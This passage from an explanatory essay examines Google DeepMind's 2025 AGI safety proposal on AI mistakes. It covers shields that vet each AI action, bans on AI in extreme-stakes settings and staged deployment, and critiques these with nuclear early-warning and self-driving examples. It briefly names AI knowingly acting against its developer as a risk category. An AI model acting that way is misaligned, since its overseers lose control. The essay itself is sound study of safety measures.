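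Independent arguments can reduce this hidden risk, because they are less likely to all be wrong. Ord and colleagues also recommend having a second team look for flaws. In many fields, experience eventually exposes a bad estimate, as when two crashes showed that Boeing's severity rating for MCAS was wrong. A mistaken nuclear launch would expose the error too late for the lesson to be useful, so officials need a larger safety margin beforehand.

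### Google DeepMind's proposal on mistakes

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent advanced AI from seriously harming humanity. It distinguishes misuse by people, AI that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, harm from interactions among many parties, and mistakes, in which the AI does not know that its output will cause harm. Its example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

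Shah and colleagues first suggest making AI more capable, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information. Where that is not enough, they suggest keeping AI out of settings where a few actions could cause severe harm, and they cite the agreement between the United States and China on nuclear launch decisions. Elsewhere, a separate system called a shield can check each action before the AI carries it out. Google used one with AI that cooled its data centres. Developers can also deploy AI in stages, starting where errors do little harm and moving to higher stakes as they fix problems, which is how Shah and colleagues describe the development of self-driving cars.

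In effect, the proposal treats irreversibility as a boundary instead of assigning it a value. A ban inside the boundary means no one has to argue about whether the risk is one in a million or one in a billion, while developers working outside it can learn from mistakes and avoid much of the loss that delay would cause.

This works only if people can recognise an extreme-stakes setting beforehand. Shah and colleagues think such settings are rare. A missile warning centre is an obvious one, but an analyst's question to a chatbot about a cargo ship looked like routine office work until aircraft had taken off. A ban that covered only AI actions would also miss that case, because the chatbot only supplied information.

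Somebody must also be willing to enforce the ban. Shah and colleagues name two areas where a mistake could most plausibly cause severe harm: research in which AI invents a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, and military applications, because competition may push governments to use AI despite the risk. The ban is therefore hardest to enforce where it matters most, and an AI company has little power over what a government builds for itself.

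The proposal also assumes that the benefits lost inside the boundary are smaller than the harm avoided. This is likely true for launch authority, where a government willing to wait would gain little from a faster machine. It is much less certain for early warning as a whole, where a good tool might prevent a war.

Shah and colleagues consider severe harm from mistakes unlikely, partly because ordinary safety engineering has worked well against human mistakes, and they leave the subject out of the rest of their paper. By "severe" they mean harm to humanity as a whole, so the deaths at Minab or Bhopal would not contradict them. But their argument depends on people keeping safeguards working, and both disasters happened after people had bypassed or switched off safeguards that were officially in place.

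Deployment in stages requires that errors at one stage resemble those at the next. City driving in good weather can teach engineers something about driving in rain, and a company can add one city at a time. Even in driving, this approach has limits. A small fleet might never have revealed the problem that arose when Waymo cars all requested help during a power cut. Nuclear early warning, by contrast, has no intermediate stage between harmless signals and a real attack.
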